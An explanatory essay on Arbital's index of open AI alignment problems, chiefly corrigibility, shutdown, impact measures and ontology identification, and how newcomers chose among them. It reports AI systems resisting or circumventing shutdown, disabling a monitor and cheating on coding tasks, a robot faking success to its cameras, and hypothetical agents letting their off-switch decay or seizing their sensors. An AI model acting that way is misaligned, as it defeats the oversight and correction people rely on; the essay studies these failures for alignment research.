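# Arbital's index of open AI alignment problems as a guide to choosing research

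## What the Arbital index was and which problems it listed

AI alignment research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence whose behaviour serves people's interests, even when it reasons better than they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first people to work on it. In the mid-2010s he wrote up much of his thinking about alignment on Arbital, a wiki for explaining technical subjects. Some of his pages there had the tag "AI alignment open problem". They formed an index of questions for researchers to take up, and the index largely reflected MIRI's research.

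Arbital's creators imagined it as a successor to Wikipedia. Work on the site had begun by 2015, but it never had a clear public opening, and would-be contributors complained that they could not tell whether they could join. In *What's up with Arbital?*, one of the site's developers explained that it had stalled because the team could not find enough people willing to write good explanations of math and disagreed about how to build a platform for debate. Yudkowsky was still writing alignment pages there and relied on the site's unusual features.

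The project ended in 2017. In later years visitors could no longer register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. The discussion forum LessWrong announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) that its team, working with MIRI, had moved Arbital's public pages to the forum in February of that year. Yudkowsky alone had written about 250,000 words of these pages, mostly on alignment.

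### Plans for a problem list

The idea of such a list predates Arbital. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, Muehlhauser (2012) recalled suggesting one in April 2011, as an intern at the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name until 2013). "Friendly AI" was the older term for an aligned AI. People who became convinced that the subject was important would ask what the technical research agenda was, and the institute had explained little of it. Muehlhauser proposed that Yudkowsky spend a month writing posts on the open problems, which a team would then restate in academic form. The project would take an estimated two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of Muehlhauser's and $40,000. Muehlhauser also thought that much of the agenda should stay secret, as one might withhold the DNA sequence of a synthetic virus.

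The LessWrong post *Open Problems* cited David Hilbert's 23 problems as a precedent. Mathematicians solved about half of them during the twentieth century. The post also cited a 2006 list of 14 problems in artificial life, which continued to guide research in that field.

Yudkowsky began to publish problems in 2013. LessWrong's *open problems* page lists his post of 6 June that year, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI", as "OPFAI #2", the second of the Open Problems in Friendly AI. That October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and two outside researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In the transcript from MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky said his next action was to "describe a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible", perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. He was more interested in gathering people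 who would do the research themselves than people who might influence someone else's project. A public list of problems suits that aim. The shared author and purpose suggest that the Arbital tag grew out of this plan.

The content changed a good deal over time. Muehlhauser's 2012 examples included two extensions of Solomonoff induction (an idealised prediction method that assumes unlimited computing power), a way to derive goals from realistic models of human decisions, and economic models of self-improving systems. None of these seems to have carried the tag on Arbital.

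### The tag and its pages

*AI alignment open problem* (Yudkowsky, 2017) defined an open problem as one that was relatively crisply stated, unsolved, and considered important, but did not specify by whom. Yudkowsky last edited the definition on 6 February 2017. The tag could apply to any page that described at least one such problem, even if the page was mostly about something else.

An archived listing of Arbital pages, grouped by tag, very probably includes the index. The listing omits the tag names, so this identification is based on the contents of one group. That group contains sixteen pages in alphabetical order, from "Averting instrumental pressures" to "Shutdown problem". All are about alignment, and several are summarized as open problems or as needing a new idea. No other group resembles it. Sixteen is therefore the best available count, but it is unconfirmed. Yudkowsky is the named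 author of fifteen of the pages, and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, is the named author of the other.

Five of the pages deal with correction and shutdown:

- Corrigibility (the page by Soares): how to build an AI that lets its makers correct it or shut it down.
- Shutdown problem: how to make an AI accept being switched off, although this interferes with whatever goal it has.
- Averting instrumental pressures: how to remove the reasons that almost any goal gives an AI to improve itself rapidly and refuse shutdown.
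- Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement: how to keep the first general AI from improving itself as fast as it can.
- Problem of fully updated deference: why an AI that is uncertain about morality may still defend its off-switch.

The obvious remedies fail. A system rewarded for shutting down whenever people want it to has a reason to make them want it, as Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), following the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong. They asked for a design in which the AI has no incentive to cause or prevent a change in its objective, has an incentive to preserve its ability to change, and holds reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the mechanism that makes the change. They knew of no design with all three properties. Uncertainty about values is not enough either. Soares and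 Fallenstein observed in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) that an agent which learns its values by observation would still resist changes to the framework it learns with, even if that framework were flawed.

Another four pages look for ways to limit what an AI does and how hard it tries:

- Low impact: how to have an AI carry out tasks with as few side effects as possible.
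- Safe impact measure: what to measure in order to know that an agent is acting safely.
- Mild optimization: how to build an AI that pursues a goal well enough and then stops, without searching for extreme solutions.
- Other-izing: what a realistic agent might do in place of maximizing, which is beyond it, or "satisficing" (accepting anything above a threshold), which seems too weak.

Impact is hard to define formally. Taylor and colleagues described a proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that compares the AI's plan π with a plan ∅ of doing nothing. Let V be a summary of the state of the world. The impact of π is then the distance between the probability distribution of V if the AI follows π and its distribution if the AI follows ∅. This measure does not separate the effects people want from unwanted ones. If the AI is asked to build someone a house, for example, its impact includes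 all the ways that moving in changes the owner's life for years afterwards, so the AI could improve its score by building the house and keeping the owner out.

Five pages concern the identification of goals, or how to tell an AI what its users mean:

- Ontology identification problem: how to keep an agent's goal tied to the same things in the world when nobody knows in advance what the agent's model of the world will look like.
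- Diamond maximizer: how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power and a complicated environment.
- Identifying ambiguous inductions: how an AI could notice that its examples fit more than one rule. A strawberry, an apple and a cherry might be examples of red fruit or of red objects.
- Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger: how to make an AI learn "glove" and not "whatever makes my user press the glove button".
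- Conservative concept boundary: how to draw a simple boundary around some examples of burritos that lets in as little else as possible, so that the next thing the AI makes really is a burrito.

Taylor and colleagues illustrated ambiguous induction with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because it had learned to detect brightness: all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one. A better system would have detected that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks in cloudy weather and requested clarification.

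The remaining two pages are more general. Under the "Non-adversarial principle", a rule for judging designs, developers should never build a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it. It is hard to say what would count as solving this, and it fits the demand for crispness least well. "Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI" collects research problems, especially ones that people could already model, for one kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A Task AGI carries out limited jobs set by its users and has no open-ended aims of its own. Yudkowsky's running example is a system that can paint cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars.

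### How the index compares with MIRI's research agendas

MIRI published two technical agendas in the same period. Soares and Fallenstein organized theirs around three questions: how to make an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their mistakes. They covered six topics and stated fourteen technical problems. Two years later, Taylor and colleagues chose eight areas closer to the machine learning of the time. They concentrated on specifying goals and tolerating errors in them, and left the general theory of reliable agents to the earlier agenda.

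| Arbital index | Soares and Fallenstein | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility; shutdown; averting instrumental pressures | Corrigibility, with shutdown as a toy problem | Averting instrumental incentives |
| Low impact; safe impact measure | Domesticity | Impact measures |
| Mild optimization; other-izing | No counterpart | Mild optimization |
| Identifying ambiguous inductions | Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification |
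| Conservative concept boundary | No counterpart | Conservative concepts |
| Ontology identification; diamond maximizer | Ontology identification | No direct counterpart |
| Look where I'm pointing | No direct counterpart | Generalizable environmental goals, in part |
| No tagged page | Decision theory; logical uncertainty; Vingean reflection; naturalized induction | No counterpart |
| No tagged page | No direct counterpart | Robust human imitation; informed oversight |

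The index matches the 2016 agenda much more closely than it matches the fourteen problems from 2014. Five of the agenda's eight areas have a direct counterpart among the tagged pages, and a sixth has a partial one. Only four of the 2014 problems have a direct counterpart.

Seven of the ten problems without a tagged page belong to the theory of reliable agents, the core of what MIRI called agent foundations. Decision theory is about which action is best for an agent, including when it plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Logical uncertainty concerns a reasoner that knows exactly how a machine works but cannot calculate what it will do. Vingean reflection is about how an agent can reason about a smarter successor whose choices it cannot work out in advance. Naturalized induction is about how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent. A reader who treated the index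 as MIRI's whole programme would have missed all ten of these problems, out of fourteen in its 2014 agenda.

There is little evidence that this reflects a change of mind. Arbital had pages on Vingean reflection and on agents that build successors like themselves, and a separate set of pages on decision theory. Yudkowsky may have thought those problems too vague for the tag, or he may not have finished tagging.

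Human imitation and informed oversight (training a system to act in ways that a supervisor can accurately assess) also had pages on Arbital, but apparently no tag. Taylor and colleagues wrote that both problems owed a great deal to Paul Christiano, a researcher with a distinct approach to alignment. The apparent lack of tags is consistent with an index that followed Yudkowsky's priorities more closely than those of MIRI as a whole, but incomplete tagging would again produce the same result.

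The lean towards Task AGI is easier to show. Arbital's outline of the subject, *AI alignment*, lists five of the sixteen pages under Task AGI: the list of subproblems, low impact, mild optimization, conservative concepts and "Look where I'm pointing". It lists another five under corrigibility, which matters most for a system that goes on taking instructions. The outline contrasts Task AGI with "autonomous AGI", a system meant to act without further direction, which it describes as the hardest kind of friendly AI to build. The sixteen pages do not include Yudkowsky's proposed goal for such a system, "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what people would want if they knew and understood more).

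The agendas and the tag also had different criteria for including problems. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that allowed immediate progress, that few others were studying, that concerned alignment in particular, and that people could not safely leave to later AI systems. The tag had no condition about progress, so it could include a crisp, important, unsolved problem that nobody knew how to start on.

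### What survives at the tag's address

The tag page moved to LessWrong with the rest of Arbital but lost its list of pages. It now shows only the two-paragraph definition. The sixteen pages it listed are still on LessWrong. All of them appear in an imported copy of the Arbital outline, to which the importers added the decision theory articles, but the outline is arranged by subject, so they are scattered among well over a hundred others. Only two, on corrigibility and mild optimization, are among the nineteen entries that the LessWrong team put at the top of its recommended reading from Arbital.

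LessWrong also has its own "open problems" tag, which is easy to confuse with the Arbital one. The LessWrong tag covers forum posts from 2009 to at least October 2025, on subjects well beyond Yudkowsky's list. To see the Arbital index as a list, a reader has to find the unnamed group in the archived listing.

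## How the pages told newcomers to choose a problem

The sixteen tagged pages contain many problems for newcomers but no recommended order for working on them. Most of Yudkowsky's advice on where to begin is on two pages. *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem* covers how to approach the field, and the list of Task AGI subproblems, which is one of the sixteen, includes a short note on methods.

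### Starting small

Yudkowsky wrote the advice page for people who arrive with a single idea that they think solves everything, such as a simple goal for the AI or a large diagram full of boxes. He thought any such idea was very probably wrong, and suggested that they do the following instead:

- Learn what people in the field see as the standard difficulties, and so what questions a new approach will face.
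- Pick one subproblem and contribute something nonobvious about it, without necessarily solving it. Someone with a grand scheme could show exactly how it solves one subproblem.
- Study earlier proposals and why people think they fail.
- Offer an idea so crisp that, if it is wrong, somebody could show this today and not in 20 years' time.

Newcomers could also start by finding a clear flaw in someone else's proposal. Yudkowsky thought this was easier than inventing a proposal. Most alignment proposals fail, so a critic who assumes that one is broken or incomplete is more likely to be right than an inventor who assumes that their own works and solves everything. This argument only concerns the odds of being right. A critic who points out a flaw that everyone knows about adds nothing, so newcomers have good reason to read about the failed proposals first.

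Yudkowsky also cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who reported that people find better solutions when they discuss a problem thoroughly before they discuss any answers. Dawes had observed that people seem more likely to discuss answers too early as problems get harder.

The pages on corrigibility show how far one can narrow a problem. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, reduced the general question of correction to a single button that suspends the AI to disk, then divided that problem into two parts. The first is to write a goal that means "suspend yourself safely", with no hidden copy left running. The second is to build an agent that switches to this goal when someone presses the button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Arbital's *Utility indifference* assumes that a good shutdown goal already exists and covers only the switch, a problem small enough that a few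 lines of algebra can refute a proposed answer.

### Three ways of working

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, named three ways to make progress on a subproblem:

- Machine-learning examples: look for the problem, and for possible solutions, in current machine learning.
- Toy models: build a small model of one part of the problem and hope to observe something that experienced researchers did not predict.
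- Unbounded analysis: work out mathematically what an agent with unlimited computing power would do, in a setup precise enough for other people to check.

Yudkowsky did not explain how to match a problem to a method, but the examples suggest that machine learning is the natural choice when today's systems already show the fault. Christiano described such a case in the comments on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. He had heard about it from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose team had trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot, and then to do whatever it would recognize as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, but in a position that made it look to the cameras as if it were inside. This is the "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" problem in a real machine. Christiano believed that the team had fixed it by giving the robot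 information about its joint positions, and warned that the case did not show the full difficulty.

Toy models help when the fault depends on an option that current systems lack but a small simulated world can provide, such as a button that disables the off-switch. Unbounded analysis suits faults that more intelligence would not fix. In mild optimization, for example, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold could accept a plan to rewrite itself as a maximizer, so it is clear without an experiment that the threshold gives no lasting protection.

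### Conservative concepts as a machine-learning problem

Conservative concept boundaries may be the easiest of the sixteen problems for someone who knows machine learning to start on. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the problem with a hidden rule that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that matches these answers, but it also admits −1 and 9^999. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is still simple and admits far fewer numbers, and "all primes between 3 and 19" admits fewer again. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest, but Yudkowsky did not count it as simple. In a two-sentence comment that anyone can check, Emma Borhanian asked whether this last rule was really more complex than the one about primes, which needs a definition of "prime".

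The burrito problem applies the same idea to the physical world. Users show an AI five burritos and five other objects, and want it to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, that rule may not exclude poison. The users could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might then make one with ricin. If they added that too, it might use radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky hoped that with a narrow rule people wouldn't have to think of every poison, because the new burrito would have to resemble the five good ones, which contain no poison. The rule would also have to apply to the burritos themselves and not to pictures of them, since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical.

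Commenters asked whether existing methods already did this. One wrote a training objective that penalized false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives. Another contributor replied that every classifier is in some sense supposed to avoid false positives, so a proposal has to specify how. The penalty also counts only mistakes on the training data, so if no example contains ricin, a classifier is not penalized for accepting it. A newcomer could test how much this matters by training such a classifier, having a second program search for the objects it accepts most confidently, and counting how many of them people would reject. The search is essential because Yudkowsky's main worry was that even a narrow concept might include a few dangerous cases and that a powerful optimizer would find them.

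### Utility indifference as a proposal to criticize

Christiano asked Yudkowsky for an example of a proposal in which a newcomer could find a hole. MIRI's results seemed to him only loosely related to safety, and he thought it would be a bad move to tell someone who cared about controlling AI to criticize a theorem about logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky suggested utility indifference.

Armstrong's proposal concerns an agent with two goals, one for normal work and one for shutting down. The agent has a reason to cause or prevent the press of its off-switch, depending on which goal would give it the higher score. Suppose work is worth 10 and shutdown 2. Adding a correction of 8 to the shutdown score makes them equal, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the switch.

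The correction has to change with the agent's plans, however, and this is where the hole is. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, defined it for each action *a* as

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

where U_N is the score for normal work, U_S is the score for shutdown, and E stands for the expected value. Now suppose that upkeep of the off-switch costs 0.1. If the agent skips the upkeep, the switch breaks, and the agent will fail to shut down when someone presses it. The shutdown goal might score that outcome at −100.

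| | Agent pays for upkeep | Agent lets the switch break |
|---|---|---|
| Score for work, if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
| Score for shutdown, if someone presses | 2 | −100 |
| Correction | 7.9 | 110 |
| Corrected score, if someone presses | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent lets the switch break because doing so scores 10 rather than 9.9, whether or not anyone presses the switch. A score of −1,000,000 for the failed shutdown would make no difference, since the correction would grow to match. Soares and colleagues proved in general that the agent will not accept any loss, however small, to make sure that it or its successors can still shut down. In their example, an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop on command.

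Soares and colleagues found another flaw. Before the switch is pressed, the agent acts as if it never will be. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. It therefore has an incentive to arrange its own shutdown after any bad news. Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but they considered the upkeep problem harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoided the upkeep problem, but its agent acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

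Arbital also records attempted repairs. One was to give the two goals fixed weights, as if the chance of a press were always 25%. Such an agent could resolve to press the switch if an asteroid hits the Earth, and would then act as if the chance of a hit had fallen from 99% to 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful rule that ignores whatever causes the press. The page gives only a suspected flaw in this rule, that the agent might come to treat the actual world as almost impossible, which gave a newcomer in 2016 an unusually clear place to start.

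### What later work on shutdown has repaired

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning algorithms are safely interruptible, meaning they do not learn to avoid interruptions. Q-learning, a common algorithm, rates a situation by the best next step available, so an interruption does not lower its estimate. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the guarantee covers only particular algorithms in the limit of long training. It also assumes an agent that cannot modify itself, so it does not address upkeep.

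*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies a robot that can disable its off-switch. A robot that aims to serve a person, but is unsure what the person wants, has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person's attempt to press it is evidence that the robot is about to make a mistake. This works only if the robot already has the right aim. Even then, if it could get the same information another way, it might prefer to disable the switch, find out more and decide for itself.

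The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length, and so have no reason to prolong their own operation. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to behave this way. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of run and chose between the lengths almost at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objected to what such agents give up. If pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five and brings another coin within reach, an ordinary agent presses it, but Thornley's kind of agent does so only about half the time.

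Much of this research defines its task in a way that leaves out the upkeep problem. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem has three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its job well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses nearly the same conditions. Thorstad explicitly set aside the repair and preservation of safety measures. The omission is partly excusable because it is hard to say how much upkeep is right. Soares and colleagues pointed out that an agent told to protect its off-switch above all else might waste enormous resources checking it repeatedly.

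Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, addressed more of the original problem. Hudson's agent can refuse any shutdown request without losing anything, so it has no reason to give anything up to prevent one. The designer then scores each action as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only this score, so it picks the same actions as before but accepts the request. Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. With the new goal, they disabled the monitor in 1% of cases, down from 73%, but still cheated about 90% of the time.

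Even so, the upkeep problem seems to survive in the basic version. If the agent scores each action as though it will refuse shutdown, maintaining the switch still yields 9.9 and neglecting it yields 10. Hudson noted that developers must make disrupting the channel for requests at least slightly worse for the agent than leaving it intact, but neglect saves money. An extended version adds a large penalty for creating successors that resist correction, but it assumes a known list of the actions that would create them. Hudson has therefore solved much of the 2015 problem, but someone must still foresee how a switch can fail.

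People can now work on the shutdown problem in all three ways. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions about how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. These experiments measure whether current models comply, not whether an agent has any incentive to resist.

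### Christiano's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

Christiano shared the worry that newcomers would repeat existing work, but was not convinced that they should pick a subproblem from MIRI's list, because he thought it very unclear whether people in the field had divided the problem correctly. He imagined a community that thinks of AI safety as a list of things robots might do, such as injuring people, offending them or stealing. A visitor tells the community that it needs a better account of logical uncertainty and sets out a long agenda. Its members suggest that the visitor start with a subproblem, like preventing robots from injuring people. Christiano admitted that the comparison was unfair, but thought it showed how an outsider might feel about MIRI's advice.

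Some promising approaches also look like attempts to solve everything at once. Christiano's examples were inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's goals from their behaviour, and his own "act-based" agents, which choose each step by predicting what their users would want or approve. Such approaches divide into different parts from those on Yudkowsky's list.

Many items on the list might not need separate solutions. Christiano wanted people to reject plans with huge side effects so that the AI would learn to avoid them. Learning had worked better than hand-coding, and later researchers would have stronger learning systems, so it made sense to work first on whatever learning could not handle. Christiano (2016) gives the example of an AI that makes burritos. If some process can decide what counts as a burrito, given enough time, then the AI can learn the concept "definitely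 a burrito" and earn its reward by making those, and nobody has to design a conservative concept. The process can use 50 times the AI's resources if developers run it on only 1% of cases.

Christiano's last complaint was about tone. He thought the advice might suit a random person on LessWrong, but a machine learning researcher new to the subject could find it condescending, especially as the research community knew much more than MIRI about how to do good research. Arbital made this worse by presenting pages without their authors' names, as if they stated a consensus.

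Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He agreed that the page was "problematic in present form", thought his colleague Rob Bensinger should probably rewrite it, and made a couple of edits to aim it more clearly at cranks and remove language Christiano had singled out. A phrase about "respect in the field", which Christiano had quoted, is gone. Yudkowsky also apologized for the limits of Arbital, which in June 2016 was focusing on explanation rather than debate. But he still wanted to know what to do about people, some of them prestigious, who think they have solved the whole problem in 15 seconds.

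He worried that act-based agents were too simple an idea to solve as much as was claimed for them. Still, he thought Christiano had stated the idea clearly enough to be criticized, and that it was fine to build a large structure and defend it in detail. This reply weakens the page's main advice. If a whole approach is acceptable when it is clear enough to criticize, then precision matters most, and working on a small problem is just the easiest way to achieve it.

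Yudkowsky conceded less about learning. Christiano thought they could at least agree to treat the difficulty of each item as an empirical question. Yudkowsky feared that the answer would come too late, because a simple system might learn a concept perfectly when its test resembled its training, leaving the part that mattered untested. A system that had learned how people classify burritos might produce a strange object whose appearance made people certain it was a burrito. However, he was "not against trying both approaches in parallel".

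### Signs of a bad choice

Yudkowsky's own test suggests that it is a warning sign when nobody can say what would show the work to be wrong. He made this complaint about Christiano's approach in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. He expected to point out a case where users would mistakenly approve something fatal, to hear that some unstated detail prevented it, and to repeat this several times. He wanted a design with every variable specified, like AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A newcomer who keeps adding details to an idea to answer objections does not yet have a claim that anyone can check.

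It is also a bad sign if the work depends on an unstated assumption. News reports presented Orseau and Armstrong's paper as a general solution to the off-switch problem, although it covered only agents that could not modify themselves. Stating an assumption lets critics dispute it directly. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that AI systems would often avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations, on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. Thorstad disputed that assumption, replying that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

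Finally, a subproblem may matter only under one picture of AI. In the comments on *identify goal concept*, another Arbital page, a reader told Yudkowsky that such questions need at least some model of a powerful AI in which they make sense. Yudkowsky answered that they had "obvious unbounded formulations", but granted that the idea of a separate goal was more elusive in a modern neural network. The low impact problem raises a similar doubt. Christiano proposed replacing a Task AGI that consults its users with one that usually predicts their answers and consults them only occasionally. If those predictions are good enough to prevent disasters, a separate measure of impact loses much of its value. Yudkowsky thought a cautious, limited AI would more likely than not be much easier to build than one that understood everything people want. In that case, the measure could be essential.

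Yudkowsky listed the problems of a fully autonomous AI before considering a Task AGI, because people who start with the easier case may discard problems too soon. This order does not show which problems would disappear if Christiano were right about learning, so a newcomer would have to ask that separately.

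## Two listed problems and the people who took them up

Few people left a record of working on a problem from the index. The best-documented cases concern ontology identification and mild optimization. Only one of them, a master's thesis from Estonia, clearly relied on an Arbital page. The cases include only people who published something, and not those who tried a problem and gave up, so they cannot show how often newcomers succeeded.

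### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) describes an agent with an unrealistically large computer and a deliberately simple goal, to make as much diamond as possible. A carbon atom counts as diamond while it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the agent's score is the total time carbon atoms spend in that state. An early version of the page had three atoms, until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether it should be four.

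Building a diamond maximizer doesn't require explaining human values to the agent or making it run on real hardware, but Yudkowsky wanted to show that the task is still extremely hard. A full diamond maximizer would have to reason about its own hardware, build successors and deal with other agents that can predict it. An easier version removes these difficulties by putting the agent's computer outside the world it acts on, where it meets no agents like itself. The main remaining difficulty is telling the agent what a diamond is.

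Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, to explain why computing power does not help. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its sensory input and gives the most weight to those that predict it well. Its designers know that the programs' outputs are predictions of, say, a webcam's signal, but they do not know what anything inside a program means. One program might contain a model of every atom in the world, and another might simulate a civilization that has evolved to make predictions. No general rule finds the number of diamonds in both. Unlimited computing power lets AIXI consider all these programs, but it does not tell anyone where to look inside them. If the designers instead rewarded AIXI for seeing diamonds, it could seize control of its webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

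### An agent that believes only in atoms

One remedy is to restrict the agent to models in one fixed format. In Arbital's example, the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms. Each atom in its model has a type and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, so the designers can write a goal that counts type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four others.

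AIXI-atomic should make diamonds in a universe of classical atoms, but our universe has nuclei and quantum fields. A person who learned this would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and would go on making diamonds. AIXI-atomic cannot do so, because none of its hypotheses includes protons as basic parts. The simplest hypothesis that fits its observations is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent therefore tries to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

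Letting the agent believe in quarks would not help if its goal still counted only fundamental carbon atoms. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 − ε to universes made of quarks, where its score is a constant c whatever it does. The expected score of an action *a* is then

(1 − ε)c + ε E[D | a]

where D is the amount of diamond in a universe with fundamental carbon atoms. The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the agent's choice, even if ε is one in a billion. The agent bases all its decisions on worlds that it thinks almost certainly do not exist.

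Arbital calls the missing step "utility rebinding", which means redefining the goal sensibly when the model changes. Yudkowsky knew of no candidate formula for it. The step also involves judgement. Carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons does not settle whether it counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. A real AI would probably face the problem long before it discovered new physics, because it would find more efficient ways to represent things it already knew.

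### Suggested lines of research

The page offered several ways to start:

- Readable models: limit the agent to a language whose categories people can inspect, such as a network of causes and effects. This fails if the best network is just a simulation of some other, unreadable program.
- Matching descriptions: search the model for things with the right structure, such as an atom with four similar neighbours in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search whenever the model changes.
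- Tracing causes: identify diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Arbital credits Christiano with a strange objection to this. A distant superintelligence could choose to simulate many such AIs, which would make it the most probable cause of what they see.
- Asking the programmers: have the agent ask when several things fit the description. It must then identify its programmers, which may raise the same problem again.
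- Models with several levels: let the agent think about wings when it designs aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. Even a theory with two levels would have been major progress.

Arbital also outlined a toy project that is unusually close to an assignment for a newcomer. A researcher would take a simple causal network, choose a goal about the cause of the cause of the agent's sensory data, and write a program to find that cause in whatever model the agent learned. A later step would introduce new information that changes the model.

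An unsigned commenter thought the problem was an artefact of the diamond example, which tempts people to specify a model of the world by hand. The commenter argued that an AI that can learn what "programmer" means can presumably use the same process to relearn it under a new theory of physics. Six months later the commenter still thought so, and added that people at MIRI fell back on a subtler justification that nobody seemed to have published. But the commenter accepted that making agents care about things in the world was a real problem. The objection is strongest against definitions in terms of atoms, which the page also expected to fail.

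### A thesis in Tartu

Rao Pärnpuu took up the problem as a philosophy student at the University of Tartu. In a footnote to the thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), Pärnpuu explained that it had to rely on Arbital for an overview of many recent discussions because the subject was new and had seen little formal work. Pärnpuu presumed that Yudkowsky had written the Arbital page but cited it under Arbital's name because the page did not identify its author.

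Pärnpuu's thesis drew on Arbital for a definition of the problem, the difficulty of finding "diamond" inside AIXI, the idea of a readable model, and an account of what happens to an agent that believes only in atoms. It also cited several MIRI papers by Soares and Fallenstein, and credited Peter de Blanc with first defining the problem in 2011.

Pärnpuu's own contribution was to divide the problem into cases. In some, the model becomes more or less detailed. The easiest of these have a "bridge law", which connects a term in one theory to a term in another, as physicists connect heat to the motion of molecules. Cases are harder when one category corresponds to several things at the lower level. Pain, for example, may have a different physical basis in a human and a chimpanzee. In the hardest cases, the two theories' concepts do not match.

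In other cases the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. A pointing finger may be neutral in one culture and very insulting in another. Pärnpuu also discussed goals that rest on a mistake. For example, people in the Middle Ages might have built a machine to fight disease by killing witches, but no bridge law connects witches to bacteria.

Pärnpuu concluded that looking for one universal solution was naive and that researchers should start with the easier cases, although a unified theory might come eventually. Neural networks might even solve the problem without anyone being able to locate their concepts.

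This division makes the subject easier to discuss but does not address its hardest part. A bridge law is useful to designers who know both theories, but Pärnpuu had stressed that designers cannot predict what the agent will learn. The agent would have to find the bridge law itself and apply it as the designers would have wished, which is again the problem of utility rebinding. The thesis contains no algorithm or experiment, so it used none of the three methods that Yudkowsky had suggested for such problems.

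### The diamond in later research

In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano doubted that making diamonds was much easier than what people really care about. He later returned to ontology identification in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and leave a convincing image in front of the cameras. A second program, the "reporter", therefore has to use the first one's internal workings to report whether the diamond is still there.

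People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge themselves. In those cases, a reporter that outputs what a person would believe after watching the video does just as well as one that outputs what the AI knows. Nobody has to define a diamond in terms of atoms, but someone still has to find the diamond in an unfamiliar model.

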